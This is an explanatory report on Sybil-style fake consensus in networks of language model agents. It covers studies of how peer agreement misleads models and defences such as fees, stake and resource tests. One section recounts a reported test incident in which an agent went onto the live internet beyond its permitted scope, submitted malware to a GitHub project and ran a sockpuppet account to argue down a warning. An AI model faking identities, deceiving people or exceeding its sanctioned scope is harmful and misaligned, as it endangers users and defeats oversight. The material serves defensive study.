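# Defending networks of language model agents against Sybil-style fake consensus

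## What is a Sybil attack, and how can it produce fake consensus among agents?

In a Sybil attack, one party joins a system under several identities and presents them as separate participants. If the system decides anything by counting participants, that party is counted more than once. This is an old problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server, and it also affects online polls, product reviews and blockchains. It now affects networks of AI agents too, which exchange messages, vote on answers and rate one another, often with no way of telling who is behind a message.

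The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper *The Sybil Attack*, which used it for the forging of multiple identities and credited a colleague, Brian Zill, with suggesting it. The name alludes to *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Some earlier writers on peer-to-peer systems used the term "pseudospoofing", and people on internet forums usually call such identities "sockpuppets".

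Douceur was concerned with redundancy in peer-to-peer systems, which kept copies of a file on several remote machines so that one faulty machine could not destroy it, or split a task among several so that no single machine had all of it. Both precautions work only if the machines are distinct. A computer that picks five remote identities to hold five copies may have picked the same machine five times, which leaves it with effectively one copy. Douceur argued that, under realistic conditions, nobody can rule this out without a central authority to vouch for identities.

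### Agents, identities and principals

A language model agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, decides what to do and acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the agent's tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Many instances of the same design can run at once, each with its own context. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that controls it and answers for it.

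An identity is the name, account or key under which a participant appears to others. Douceur treats persistence from one message to the next as its essential property, and the simplest form is a short fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Such an identity is very hard to steal. But anyone who can generate one key can generate a thousand, so proving that a message comes from a given identity does not show that two identities belong to different parties.

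A company can run a hundred agents under its own name without deceiving anyone, but the agents become Sybil identities if it presents them as a hundred separate participants. A high ratio of agents to people is therefore only weak evidence of an attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues take this as some evidence of identity fabrication, but it could also reflect people openly running large numbers of agents. The ratio matters if anything on the platform treats one person's 88 agents as 88 separate opinions.

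### Where the number of agents matters

The simplest case is a majority vote. Suppose an agent asks ten honest peers whether a software package is safe to install, and each peer independently answers such questions correctly 70% of the time. If the package is unsafe, on average seven peers answer "unsafe" and three answer "safe". With that split, the agent doesn't install the package. But if an attacker adds five fake identities that all answer "safe", the vote becomes eight to seven for "safe" and the agent installs it, even though no honest peer has changed its answer.

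The attacker needs as many fakes as the honest margin to tie the vote, and one more to win it. With a hundred honest peers, the average margin would be 40 and the attacker would need 41 fakes to win, so a bigger honest crowd helps only if making fakes takes effort or resources.

Seven to three is an average, and the honest count varies around it. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

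| Fake identities | "Unsafe" wins | Tie | "Safe" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 65% | none | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 38% | none | 62% |
| 8 | 3% | 12% | 85% |

With no fakes, the majority is right 85% of the time, which is why the agent asks ten peers instead of one. Three fakes are too few to change the outcome in the average case, but they still lower the majority's accuracy to 65%. The agent would then do better to ask a single honest peer.

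Fake identities can also distort ratings. Before dealing with an unknown counterparty, an agent may look up how its earlier dealings went. Reid and colleagues give the example of one party that holds four identities, three of which report good experiences with the fourth. Anyone who checks the fourth finds a clean history and several apparently unrelated customers, and a genuine complaint gets lost among the praise. Fake product reviews mislead people in the same way. Fake ratings can also affect votes. If the agent in the package example consults only well-rated peers, or gives their answers more weight, an attacker can use some identities to raise the ratings of others before the question about the package comes up.

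Often, though, the agent just reads several reports that agree and becomes more confident, without a ballot or a score. Suppose it starts with no view about the package and treats each answer as an independent report from a source that is right 70% of the time, whether the package is safe or unsafe. Each "unsafe" then multiplies the odds that the package is unsafe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "safe" divides them by 7/3. Seven "unsafe" reports against three "safe" ones leave a net four for "unsafe", and (7/3)⁴ is about 30, so the odds are about 30 to 1 that the package is unsafe. Adding five fake "safe" reports makes the odds 7 to 3 that it is safe, and adding ten makes them about 160 to 1. Even a single fake, which would leave the average vote unchanged, cuts the agent's original odds from 30 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the attacker's fakes violate its assumption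 that every report is independent.

How often Sybil attacks happen today depends on who can add agents to a network. An outsider cannot register extra voters if a single organisation creates all the agents. Reid and colleagues therefore place Sybil attacks in what they call open environments, where agents deal with unknown counterparties over infrastructure that no central authority governs. Their consultations with industry in mid-2026 also suggested that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The infrastructure for open environments is also at an early stage. One example they give is Project NANDA at MIT, which is building a registry where agents can find one another and see signals such as accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. Those signals come from agents' reports about each other, so no operator is responsible for the resulting score.

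### Four causes of misleading agreement

An agent that sees a majority for "safe" cannot tell from the count alone what caused the majority. Sybil identities are one possible cause, and at least three others can produce the same count.

Distinct parties may collude. Five software vendors that all profit from the package, each with one agent, could have their agents answer "safe", and the count would again be eight to seven. The five identities would belong to five separate parties, but their answers would not be independent. The vendors may not need an agreement to do this. Reid and colleagues also count it as collusion when agents of different principals drift into coordinated behaviour by observing each other's actions.

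An attacker can also take over agents that belong to honest principals, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in something the agents read. This takes fewer agents than adding new identities, because each captured peer that would have answered "unsafe" moves one vote to the other side. Two captured peers produce a tie at five each and three flip the result, whereas the attacker needed four new identities for a tie and five to flip the result. Reid and colleagues count this as a form of Sybil attack, since one party speaks through many identities. The distinction between captured agents and new identities still matters to defenders, because a captured agent has a genuine identity, a genuine principal and quite possibly a good record.

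The last cause involves no attacker. Honest agents that run the same model, or share training data or a prompt, tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten peers always give the same answer, which is "unsafe" 70% of the time and "safe" 30% of the time. The average vote is still seven to three, but the majority is right only 70% of the time instead of 85%, and its wrong answers are unanimous.

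A perfect register would give every principal exactly one vote. The Sybil attacker's five identities would then count as one, and the count would go back to seven against four. But the colluding vendors would keep all five votes, the captured peers would keep theirs, and ten honest peers with different owners but the same model would keep all ten. Even a defence that works perfectly against Sybil identities can therefore leave an agent just as badly misled by one of these other groups.

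Conformity, in which an agent changes its answer towards the one its peers give, can make any of the four worse. If the honest peers see the fakes' answers before giving their own, some may switch, and each switch moves the margin by two. Three fakes and one persuaded peer produce a majority of seven to six for "safe", the same margin as five fakes alone.

The terminology is not settled. Reid and colleagues use "false consensus" for a group of agents that settles on a wrong conclusion, usually with no attacker involved. Fake consensus is agreement that appears to come from many independent parties but comes from one or a few. The term describes the source of the agreement, so the conclusion can still be correct. Sybil identities can, for instance, agree on something true to build a track record.

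### The AI Security Institute incident

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had used fake identities on real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a July evaluation in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges over 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

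In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake identities to press for its approval. According to a Reuters (2026) reconstruction, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that he was mistaken. One had proposed the change, and the other posed as an engineer in Germany. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, excerpted on a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2026), the second account's comment was meant to read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

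On the project's page, two commenters therefore appeared to oppose one, but a single agent was behind both. Demir told Reuters that the replies prompted second thoughts about whether the accusation was fair. After checking the suspicion with a chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, Demir stood by the warning, and the project's creator rejected the change on security grounds. AISI likewise reports that a human maintainer refused the code, and adds that a suspicious member of the public had opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. Everyone involved could examine the change directly, which probably mattered more than the number of comments on either side. A reader with only the comments would have been in a much weaker position.

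AISI attaches many caveats. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it says the models are not commercially available in those configurations. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope, although some agents went out of bounds even with the necessary instructions. The events were few, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It could not say with confidence when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. But it concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier.

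Outside researchers interpreted the episode in different ways. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that an AI system will hack if people ask it to, and that talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, saw a persistent pattern across several developers of agents taking unauthorised routes whenever they look useful. For Sybil attacks, the two readings are compatible. AISI had told the agent to solve a challenge but had not told it to deceive anyone, and the agent came up with a second identity as a way to solve it. Permissive test conditions explain why the agent could reach GitHub, but not why it chose to fake an endorsement there.

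The target, however, was a human. According to The Record, AISI saw this as the new element, because earlier cases of AI deception documented by the evaluation organisation METR had been directed at automated graders. The incident is evidence that an agent can set up Sybil identities and run them in a live discussion without instructions to do so. It does not show how another agent would have responded in the maintainer's place.

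## How strongly do agents respond to apparent agreement among their peers?

Psychologists have studied how people respond to a unanimous group since the early 1950s. In Solomon Asch's best-known experiment, one volunteer sat among seven to nine actors, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but on some trials the actors all named the same wrong line before the volunteer answered. Volunteers gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of those trials. When one actor gave the correct answer instead, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

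In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount those figures and adapt the experiment to language models. They tested twelve models with downloadable weights and between 3 and 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again in a fresh context, along with scripted answers from seven other "participants", who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons.

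The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials on average. The six of the twelve models that could solve at least 70% of the questions unaided conformed 10.4% of the time, about a third of the rate among Asch's human volunteers. The comparison is loose because the volunteers had to contradict a room full of people out loud, while the models only read seven letters in a prompt.

Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest. The same model could conform almost 0% of the time on a task it solved reliably and more than 60% of the time on one where it struggled. Some of this conformity is sensible, because an agent that is unsure of its own answer should give more weight to other answers, and these models could not know that all seven answers came from one script. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the average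 conformity rate to 6.7%.

### Misleading an agent and correcting it

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how readily peers correct a model and how readily they mislead it, using four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. A model answered, read one-line statements from six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

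In that baseline, models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer. Models that started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 32.7% of the time in the baseline and 51.5% of the time when all six peers were right. Unanimous peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points and the rate of helpful changes by only 19.

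The baseline exaggerates this asymmetry somewhat. The correct answer already had the most votes in it, which probably made harmful changes rarer and helpful ones more common than an even split would have. The gap between the two unanimous conditions is 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%). Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, so correct peers had a harder task. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

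Wrong peers also affected models that were already wrong. Models switched 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the wrong answer that the six peers had agreed on, compared with 20.7% in the baseline. This matters for any later vote because the wrong votes converge on one option instead of being split among several.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the same four models differently. They showed each model a question it could answer confidently, followed by three short arguments for the same wrong answer, each under the name of another AI model, and a closing line stating that all three agreed. They then measured "yield", the rate at which the model's internal state just before it answered was closer to its usual pattern for the wrong answer than to its pattern for the right one.

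| Model | Correct answers abandoned with six wrong peers (Qu and colleagues) | Yield with three wrong peers (Kumarappan and Mujoo) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 15.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B appears to resist peer agreement almost completely in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. Soffer and colleagues also tested it, along with the Llama and Gemma models in the table, and none of the three conformed more than 17% of the time on average. So it makes little sense to call a model conformist or independent without describing the test.

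One difference is that Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in view and asked the question again, which may itself have suggested to the model that its answer was wrong. One of their conditions helps to check this. When all six peers said they were unsure, Llama still changed its answer 44% of the time, so a good part of its apparent conformity may come from the repeated question. Qwen changed its answer only 7.4% of the time in that condition, so its 95.5% rate needs another explanation.

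### Claimed counts, real counts and dissent

An agent often learns about agreement from a summary as well as from individual answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested how the wording of such a summary affects Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 400 humanities questions, they showed the model three anonymous arguments for the same wrong answer and changed only the summary line that followed.

| Line after the three arguments | Yield |
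|---|---|
| No statement about the answer | 36% |
| Another AI model gave this answer | 40% |
| 4 out of 3 sources give this answer | 55% |
| 100 out of 100 sources give this answer | 65% |
| 2 out of 3 sources give this answer | 66% |
| This is the correct answer | 70% |
| Experts agree on this answer | 72% |
| 3 out of 3 sources give this answer | 82% |

A claim of 100 sources had less effect than a claim of three. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that a claimed count works best when it matches the number of views on display, because the model receives three arguments and no evidence of the other 97 sources. That explanation fits the four lines that contain a count, but much of the effect doesn't depend on consensus. A bare statement of the wrong answer, with no arguments and no mention of anyone else, still produced a yield of 64%. The wording test covered only one model, and its prompt ended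 with the opening words of an answer, which forced the model to choose a letter immediately.

Even so, the same three arguments had more than twice the effect with one added sentence. Whoever writes the summary of a discussion therefore has considerable influence over the agents that read it. A system can at least count the answers itself instead of passing on a participant's claim about them.

The effect of the real number of peers is less clear. Qu and colleagues always showed six peers, and varied how many committed to an answer while the rest said they were unsure. Models changed their answers 25.3% of the time when no peers committed and 34.9% of the time when all six did. But the committed peers were evenly divided between correct and wrong answers, so this result reflects the influence of firm opinions and is little evidence about larger majorities. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the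 group size and found that yield under unanimous pressure was 80% with four peers, 81% with five and 78% with six. The proportion of peers who are wrong seems to matter more than their number, at least over this small range.

In the same experiment, a single peer who argued for the correct answer greatly reduced yield. With four peers, yield fell from 80% when all were wrong to 13% when one was right. With six, it fell from 78% to 20%. In a three-peer version, a dissenter who named the right answer without giving a reason still had most of the effect. Asch found a similar effect in people.

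Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that one correct peer among seven left average conformity practically unchanged, at 14.1% compared with 13.3%. Models of 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less, but five smaller ones conformed more, and the small and medium-sized models mostly kept the wrong answer until the correct peers approached a majority. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict. Peers gave arguments in one and only letters in the other, and the larger models in the seven-peer test already conformed so little that there was little room for a decrease. Only one of the two experiments supports relying on a single honest agent to break a fake consensus.

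Where peer messages appear in the prompt also matters. A chat model's input has separate slots for the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the results of tools it has called. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the same arguments in each slot. When three of four peers were wrong, yield was 13% in the user's slot, 60% in the slot for the model's own replies and 77% in the slot for tool results. An agent that queries other agents through a tool would receive their answers in the tool-results slot, where a lone dissenter gave it the least protection.

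Warnings work better against some messages than others. The best of five system prompts, which told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, reduced yield from 76% to 11%. When the wrong answer was stated without mentioning any other source, the same prompt only reduced yield from 64% to 50%. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step made them more stubborn in general, which is a drawback in a network where most peers are honest. Harmful changes fell from 64% to 37% when peers were unanimously wrong, but helpful changes also fell, from 53% to 33%, when peers were unanimously correct.

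### Who the peers appear to be

Soffer and colleagues also varied how peers were named or described. In one test, they told a model which family it belonged to, such as Llama or Qwen, and labelled the seven wrong peers either as members of that family or as GPT models. Conformity was 13.3% without labels. With peers from the model's own family it rose to 16.4%, and ten of the twelve models moved in that direction, but the increase was not statistically significant. With GPT peers it fell to 6.9%, a statistically significant decrease. The evidence is therefore stronger that models conform less to peers from another family than that they conform more to peers from their own. No peer was labelled as the very same model, so the test doesn't show how models respond to apparent copies of themselves.

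Even meaningless group labels affected conformity. A model assigned to "Group Blue" conformed to Blue peers 16.4% of the time and to Green peers 4.2% of the time.

Claimed credentials had a larger effect. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the wrong peers as safety-audited or safety-aligned and did not mention the model's own status, compared with 6.2% when it described them as lacking that credential. Adding a correct dissenter without the credential raised conformity to the credentialed majority further, to 28.6%. Qu and colleagues saw a smaller effect from job titles. Giving one of the six peers a title such as team leader raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% in their baseline condition. They also report that models followed titled peers more as the number of titles grew from one to five, whether those peers were right or wrong. But each additional titled peer also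 added a vote for the same answer, so the titles may explain only part of that trend.

In all these tests, the label was just text that the model could not check. A party that can choose its own label can use it to gain more influence than its numbers alone would give it.

### Public conformity and changed belief

Discussion may lead an agent to say something it would not say in private, or it may change the agent's private answer too. Social psychologists call the first public compliance and the second private acceptance. An agent that only complies can still vote correctly in a secret ballot, but one that has privately accepted a wrong answer will carry the error into its next task.

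*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports very high rates of compliance across eight models and 100 scenarios, each about a policy such as a return to the office or a ban on petrol leaf blowers. Of the 20 agents in each scenario, 16 were given a private objection to the policy and four were told to support it. After two rounds of discussion, 80% to 88% of the objectors had publicly conformed, with no consistent effect from the amount of authority behind the policy. The rate was highest for policies that a few people had mentioned casually, and an order from a chief executive did not raise it further. The choice of model mattered more, with averages from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7. Group size made no clear difference between 10 and 40 agents, although YS tested this with only one model.

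These figures are much higher than the 10.4% that Soffer and colleagues measured, but the two tasks have little in common. The questions in the earlier experiment had one correct answer, which the model had already found. A trial counted as conformity only if the model adopted its peers' specific error. The leaf-blower debate has no correct answer. The objectors' opinions came from a prompt, which also told them that most people seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in. YS also counted every statement that did not openly oppose the policy as conformity, even a polite, neutral remark. Without the two prompts that encouraged agreement, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%. This suggests that agents often keep an objection to themselves in a discussion, but not that they would give up a fact they know.

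YS then had one agent voice serious concerns and ask whether it was alone. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The discussion also misled agents about each other's views. In a follow-up with three models, objectors guessed on average that 42% to 66% of the group privately opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80%.

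Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *Believed but Not Said*, whose experiment comes closest to a Sybil attack. Ten agents running the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them had instructions to argue for a particular false answer whenever the subject came up. The others had ordinary instructions, which didn't warn them or ask them to check facts. When the question was who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, for example, the attackers argued for Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham, the correct answer. The researchers tested six models on 143 questions, chosen because the false answer hardly ever came up without prompting.

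After every round, they also asked each honest agent the question in a separate call that the other agents could not see. Another language model classified these private answers and the public messages. Without attackers, 0.6% of honest agents ended up with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three.

Anyone monitoring the discussion would have seen some doubt but little open error. With three attackers present, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When agents privately held the false answer, their public messages endorsed it about a third of the time. More often they ignored the claim or hedged, and in 7% of cases they argued against it. Agents that still held the correct answer rejected the false claim in 62% of their turns and otherwise mostly left it unchallenged.

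A secret ballot would not have protected the group. With three attackers, about four of the seven honest agents held the false answer at the end, so with the attackers' three votes, it would have received roughly seven of the ten. With one attacker, it would have received about five.

The private question asked agents to draw on "what was discussed", so they may simply have been reporting the discussion. To test this, Huang and colleagues went back to a sample of the saved conversations and asked the agents what they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no real difference either, so a wish to stay consistent with its own statements does not explain the result. When asked what the group had concluded, 14% of agents said it had settled on the false answer while they held the true one, so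 agents could evidently distinguish the group's conclusion from their own belief.

"Belief" here still means the answer an agent gives with the last five rounds of discussion in its context. The attackers did not alter the underlying model, so it would presumably answer as before without that discussion in its context. The timing of a question therefore matters, because an agent can still answer independently before it sees its peers' answers but often can't afterwards, even in private.

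The two discussion experiments probably got different results largely because of their design. YS kept each agent's private opinion in its standing instructions for the whole discussion and asked for private views before the discussion started. Huang and colleagues' agents had only their general knowledge to weigh against a repeated claim. Three attackers in ten are also a minority, and Huang and colleagues note a parallel with human groups, in which majorities tend to produce public agreement while persistent minorities have more effect on private judgement.

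Honest agents then helped spread the error. With three attackers present, an honest agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest agent had done so, and a 66% chance if five or more had. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round.

### Which agents are most exposed

Across these experiments, agents were most vulnerable when they were unsure of the answer, replied without reasoning first and saw no disagreement among their peers. In a shared discussion, a single attacker who kept repeating a claim was enough to sway them. Attackers gain even more influence if agents accept unchecked labels or summaries.

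Choosing a model that answers more questions correctly on its own does not reliably prevent it from adopting false answers. On one set of questions, Huang and colleagues found that HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly before any discussion. Under pressure from three attackers, HY3 abandoned a quarter of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80%. Adding honest agents does not reliably help either. A single honest agent facing one attacker ended up wrong 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in a group with nine honest agents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B's error rate was 83% when it was the only honest agent and 46% in the group, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was 47% as the only honest agent and 71% in the group.

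It is unclear how far these results carry over to deployed networks. The agents in these experiments had no tools, so they could not look up an author or inspect software. In the GitHub incident that AISI disclosed, the people involved could examine the code, and an agent with the same access might well resist a false consensus that would have persuaded it in a chat. Three of the five studies used scripted peers, and the other two filled each discussion with copies of one model, whereas an open network would contain a mix of models. Many of the models were small, and none of the studies included the strongest models available in late 2026. The pressure to agree may also be greater in practice. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the attackers answered doubters and encouraged agents that partly agreed, but they were told not to invent sources and had no track record or good ratings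 to make them more convincing.

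## Can fake identities be made too expensive to create?

A few persistent peers were enough to sway many of the agents in these experiments, so one defence is to limit the number of fake peers by requiring resources to create each identity. In his 2002 paper, Douceur also worked out how much this requirement can achieve.

### Testing identities by what they can spend

A computer that meets a stranger on a network can learn about it from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other strangers. Douceur argued that without the agency, two strangers can directly prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one party could not perform alone. The task therefore has to use up a limited resource.

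Douceur described tests for three resources. A computer tests communication by broadcasting a request and accepting only the replies that arrive within a set time. It tests storage by sending each identity a large block of unique data that cannot be compressed, keeping a few excerpts and later asking for them back. It tests computing power by giving each identity a puzzle based on a random number. The identity must find values that, when combined with that number and run through a scrambling function called a hash, produce an output ending in a given number of zero bits. Trial and error is the only known method, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single step.

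A test that requires resources for each identity must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. A party with r times that participant's resources can pass it about r times and appear as about r participants. In Bitcoin, "miners" use computing power to compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger. Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* that a miner at the 15th percentile had less than 0.0015% of the richest miner's computing power. A puzzle easy enough for that miner would let the richest one pass as more than 66,000 participants.

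The tester must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, but participants then have to give up most of their storage to the test.

Members could share the work of testing newcomers by accepting anyone whom q existing members vouch for, but Douceur found that this creates two new weaknesses. Attackers who control q accepted identities can vouch for as many fakes as they like. And if honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 100 honest members and q = 3, that attacker gets 33 identities.

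Douceur concluded that resource tests work only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

### The break-even fee

A network that cannot prove that identities are distinct can still try to make fake ones unprofitable. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* defines a critical value for each combination of application and attacker's goal. An attack is profitable only if the value of the goal, divided by the cost of one identity, exceeds that critical value.

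In the software package example, the attacker needs five fakes to overturn the average vote of seven to three, so the critical value is five. If each identity costs c and a successful attack is worth V, the fee deters the attacker only if 5c exceeds V. If V is $1,000, the fee must be more than $200.

The ten honest peers pay the fee too, so together they spend over $2,000 to prevent a $1,000 attack. According to *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020), defences that consume resources typically require honest identities to use at least as much as the attacker. Adding honest peers doesn't help. With 100 of them, the attacker needs 41 fakes, so the fee can fall to about $24.40, but the honest peers' total rises to about $2,440.

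The calculation also assumes the average split. An attacker who can join after seeing the honest answers would wait for a closer vote:

| Honest answers, "unsafe" to "safe" | Chance of this split | Fakes needed to win | Fee must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 10% | 1 | $1,000 |
| 6 to 4 | 20% | 3 | $333 |
| 7 to 3 | 27% | 5 | $200 |
| 8 to 2 | 23% | 7 | $143 |
| 9 to 1 | 12% | 9 | $111 |
| 10 to 0 | 3% | 11 | $91 |

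In the remaining 5% of cases, the honest majority is wrong even without fake identities. A $200 fee per identity would therefore leave the attack profitable in about 30% of votes. If the attacker has to buy identities before anyone answers, they do best with seven fakes. These raise the chance that "safe" wins from 5% to 85%, which is worth about $803 on average, so any fee above $115 per identity makes the attack lose money on average. A network can therefore charge much less if it closes registration before it asks the question.

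However, a one-off fee is a weaker deterrent each time the attacker reuses the identities. If the same five fakes can swing 20 such votes, the fee has to exceed $4,000. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* proposes a recurring fee instead.

### Work, deposits and stake

A computing puzzle works like a fee, except that participants use up electricity and hardware time instead of money. Honest participants never get back what they spend on either.

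A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants, but also on attackers. At 5% annual interest, tying up $200 for a week costs about 19 cents in lost interest, so five fake identities would cost an attacker roughly a dollar. The deposit seriously deters attackers only if they can lose it, an arrangement blockchain designers call slashing.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, uses both. It requires each identity to stake 10% of a job's value to register, so ten fakes would lock up the job's full value. A separate stake discourages agents from cheating on the job. *AgentCity* assumes that the system catches a cheat 80.5% of the time and then takes 33% of the stake. The expected loss is 0.805 × 0.33, or about 27% of the stake, so the stake must be about 3.8 times the possible gain to deter cheating. On those assumptions, the attacker in the package example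 would need to stake about $3,760, or just over $750 for each of five fakes. Each honest peer would also have to post about $750, but would get it back.

This works only if someone can establish that an identity deserves to lose its stake. For the software package, finding malware may provide that proof, if the deposits are still locked by then. Many questions never get such a clear answer, and some systems instead penalise participants who disagree with the majority. That rule is safe only while honest participants control the majority, because if fake identities win the vote, the system penalises the honest participants.

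### Counting stake instead of identities

With any of these charges, each identity can still have one vote. The alternative is to weight votes by the amount staked. If the ten honest peers each stake $100, an average of $700 supports "unsafe" and $300 supports "safe". The attacker then needs just over $400 to make "safe" win, whether it stakes the money under one identity or forty.

In Bitcoin, a miner's chance of adding the next block equals its share of all the computing power in use, so it gains nothing by registering the same machines under a thousand keys. Such a rule is Sybil-proof, meaning that extra identities never benefit their owner.

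Rewarding miners in proportion to their computing power is hard to replace with a more equal rule. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that, for miners who care only about their expected income, the proportional rule is the only one that distributes the whole reward, does not depend on miners' names, and never rewards miners for splitting into several identities or merging into one. Paying by the square root of computing power would favour small miners, but a miner with 100 units could raise its weight from 10 to 100 by splitting into 100 identities of one unit each. Paying by the square removes the benefit of splitting but encourages miners to merge.

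Kleros, an online court that settles disputes through paid jurors, applies the proportional rule to votes. Jurors stake a token called PNK, and a juror's chance of filling each seat equals their share of the total stake. One juror can fill several seats. According to Kleros, if it limited each address to one seat, or let the odds grow more slowly than the stake, dishonest users could spread their tokens over many addresses and gain an advantage over honest users who did not.

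An attacker has to stake more than all the other jurors combined to control a court reliably. Small panels are less secure than that threshold suggests. A party with 40% of the stake has a 35% chance of winning a majority of the seats on a three-person panel, but only about a 2% chance with 101 jurors. Appeals to larger panels therefore matter as much as weighting selection by stake.

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI services, requires both a fee and stake from validators, who score other participants' work. According to Bittensor's *Validating* guide, the network destroys the registration fee, and by default only the 128 validators with the most stake get a permit. The minimum stake is around 1,000 units of the network's token, TAO, or the equivalent, and serious validators typically need 20,000 or more. Bittensor's *kappa* page explains that the network finds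 the highest score supported by validators with at least half the active stake, and lowers any higher score to that level.

Because permits are limited, splitting a stake can increase an attacker's share of the admitted stake. Suppose there are three permits, three honest validators with stakes of 6, 3 and 3, and an attacker with 8. If the attacker registers once, the admitted stakes are 8, 6 and 3, and it controls 47% of the admitted total. If it registers twice with 4 each, the admitted stakes are 6, 4 and 4, and it controls 57%, despite holding only 40% of all stake. Honest backers could respond by pooling their stakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for agent economies, therefore credit Bittensor with Sybil resistance only among the validators it has already admitted. They find that in Kleros, splitting a fixed stake does not increase its combined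 weight.

### Power for the wealthy

Stake weighting assumes that no small group holds most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, tested this on almost two years of records from Bittensor's 64 active subnets, the separate marketplaces that make up the network. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority. The records end in February 2025, just before a major change to the protocol, so current figures may differ. These figures are also for wallets rather than owners, and one owner can hold several wallets. Stake is also concentrated on the Solana blockchain, where about 20 validator identities held over a third of the active stake in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026).

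Concentrated stake can make a vote less accurate even when everyone is honest. If one peer in the package example stakes $1,000 and the other nine stake $100 each, that peer decides every vote alone. The group's accuracy then falls from 85% to 70%, the same as any single peer's.

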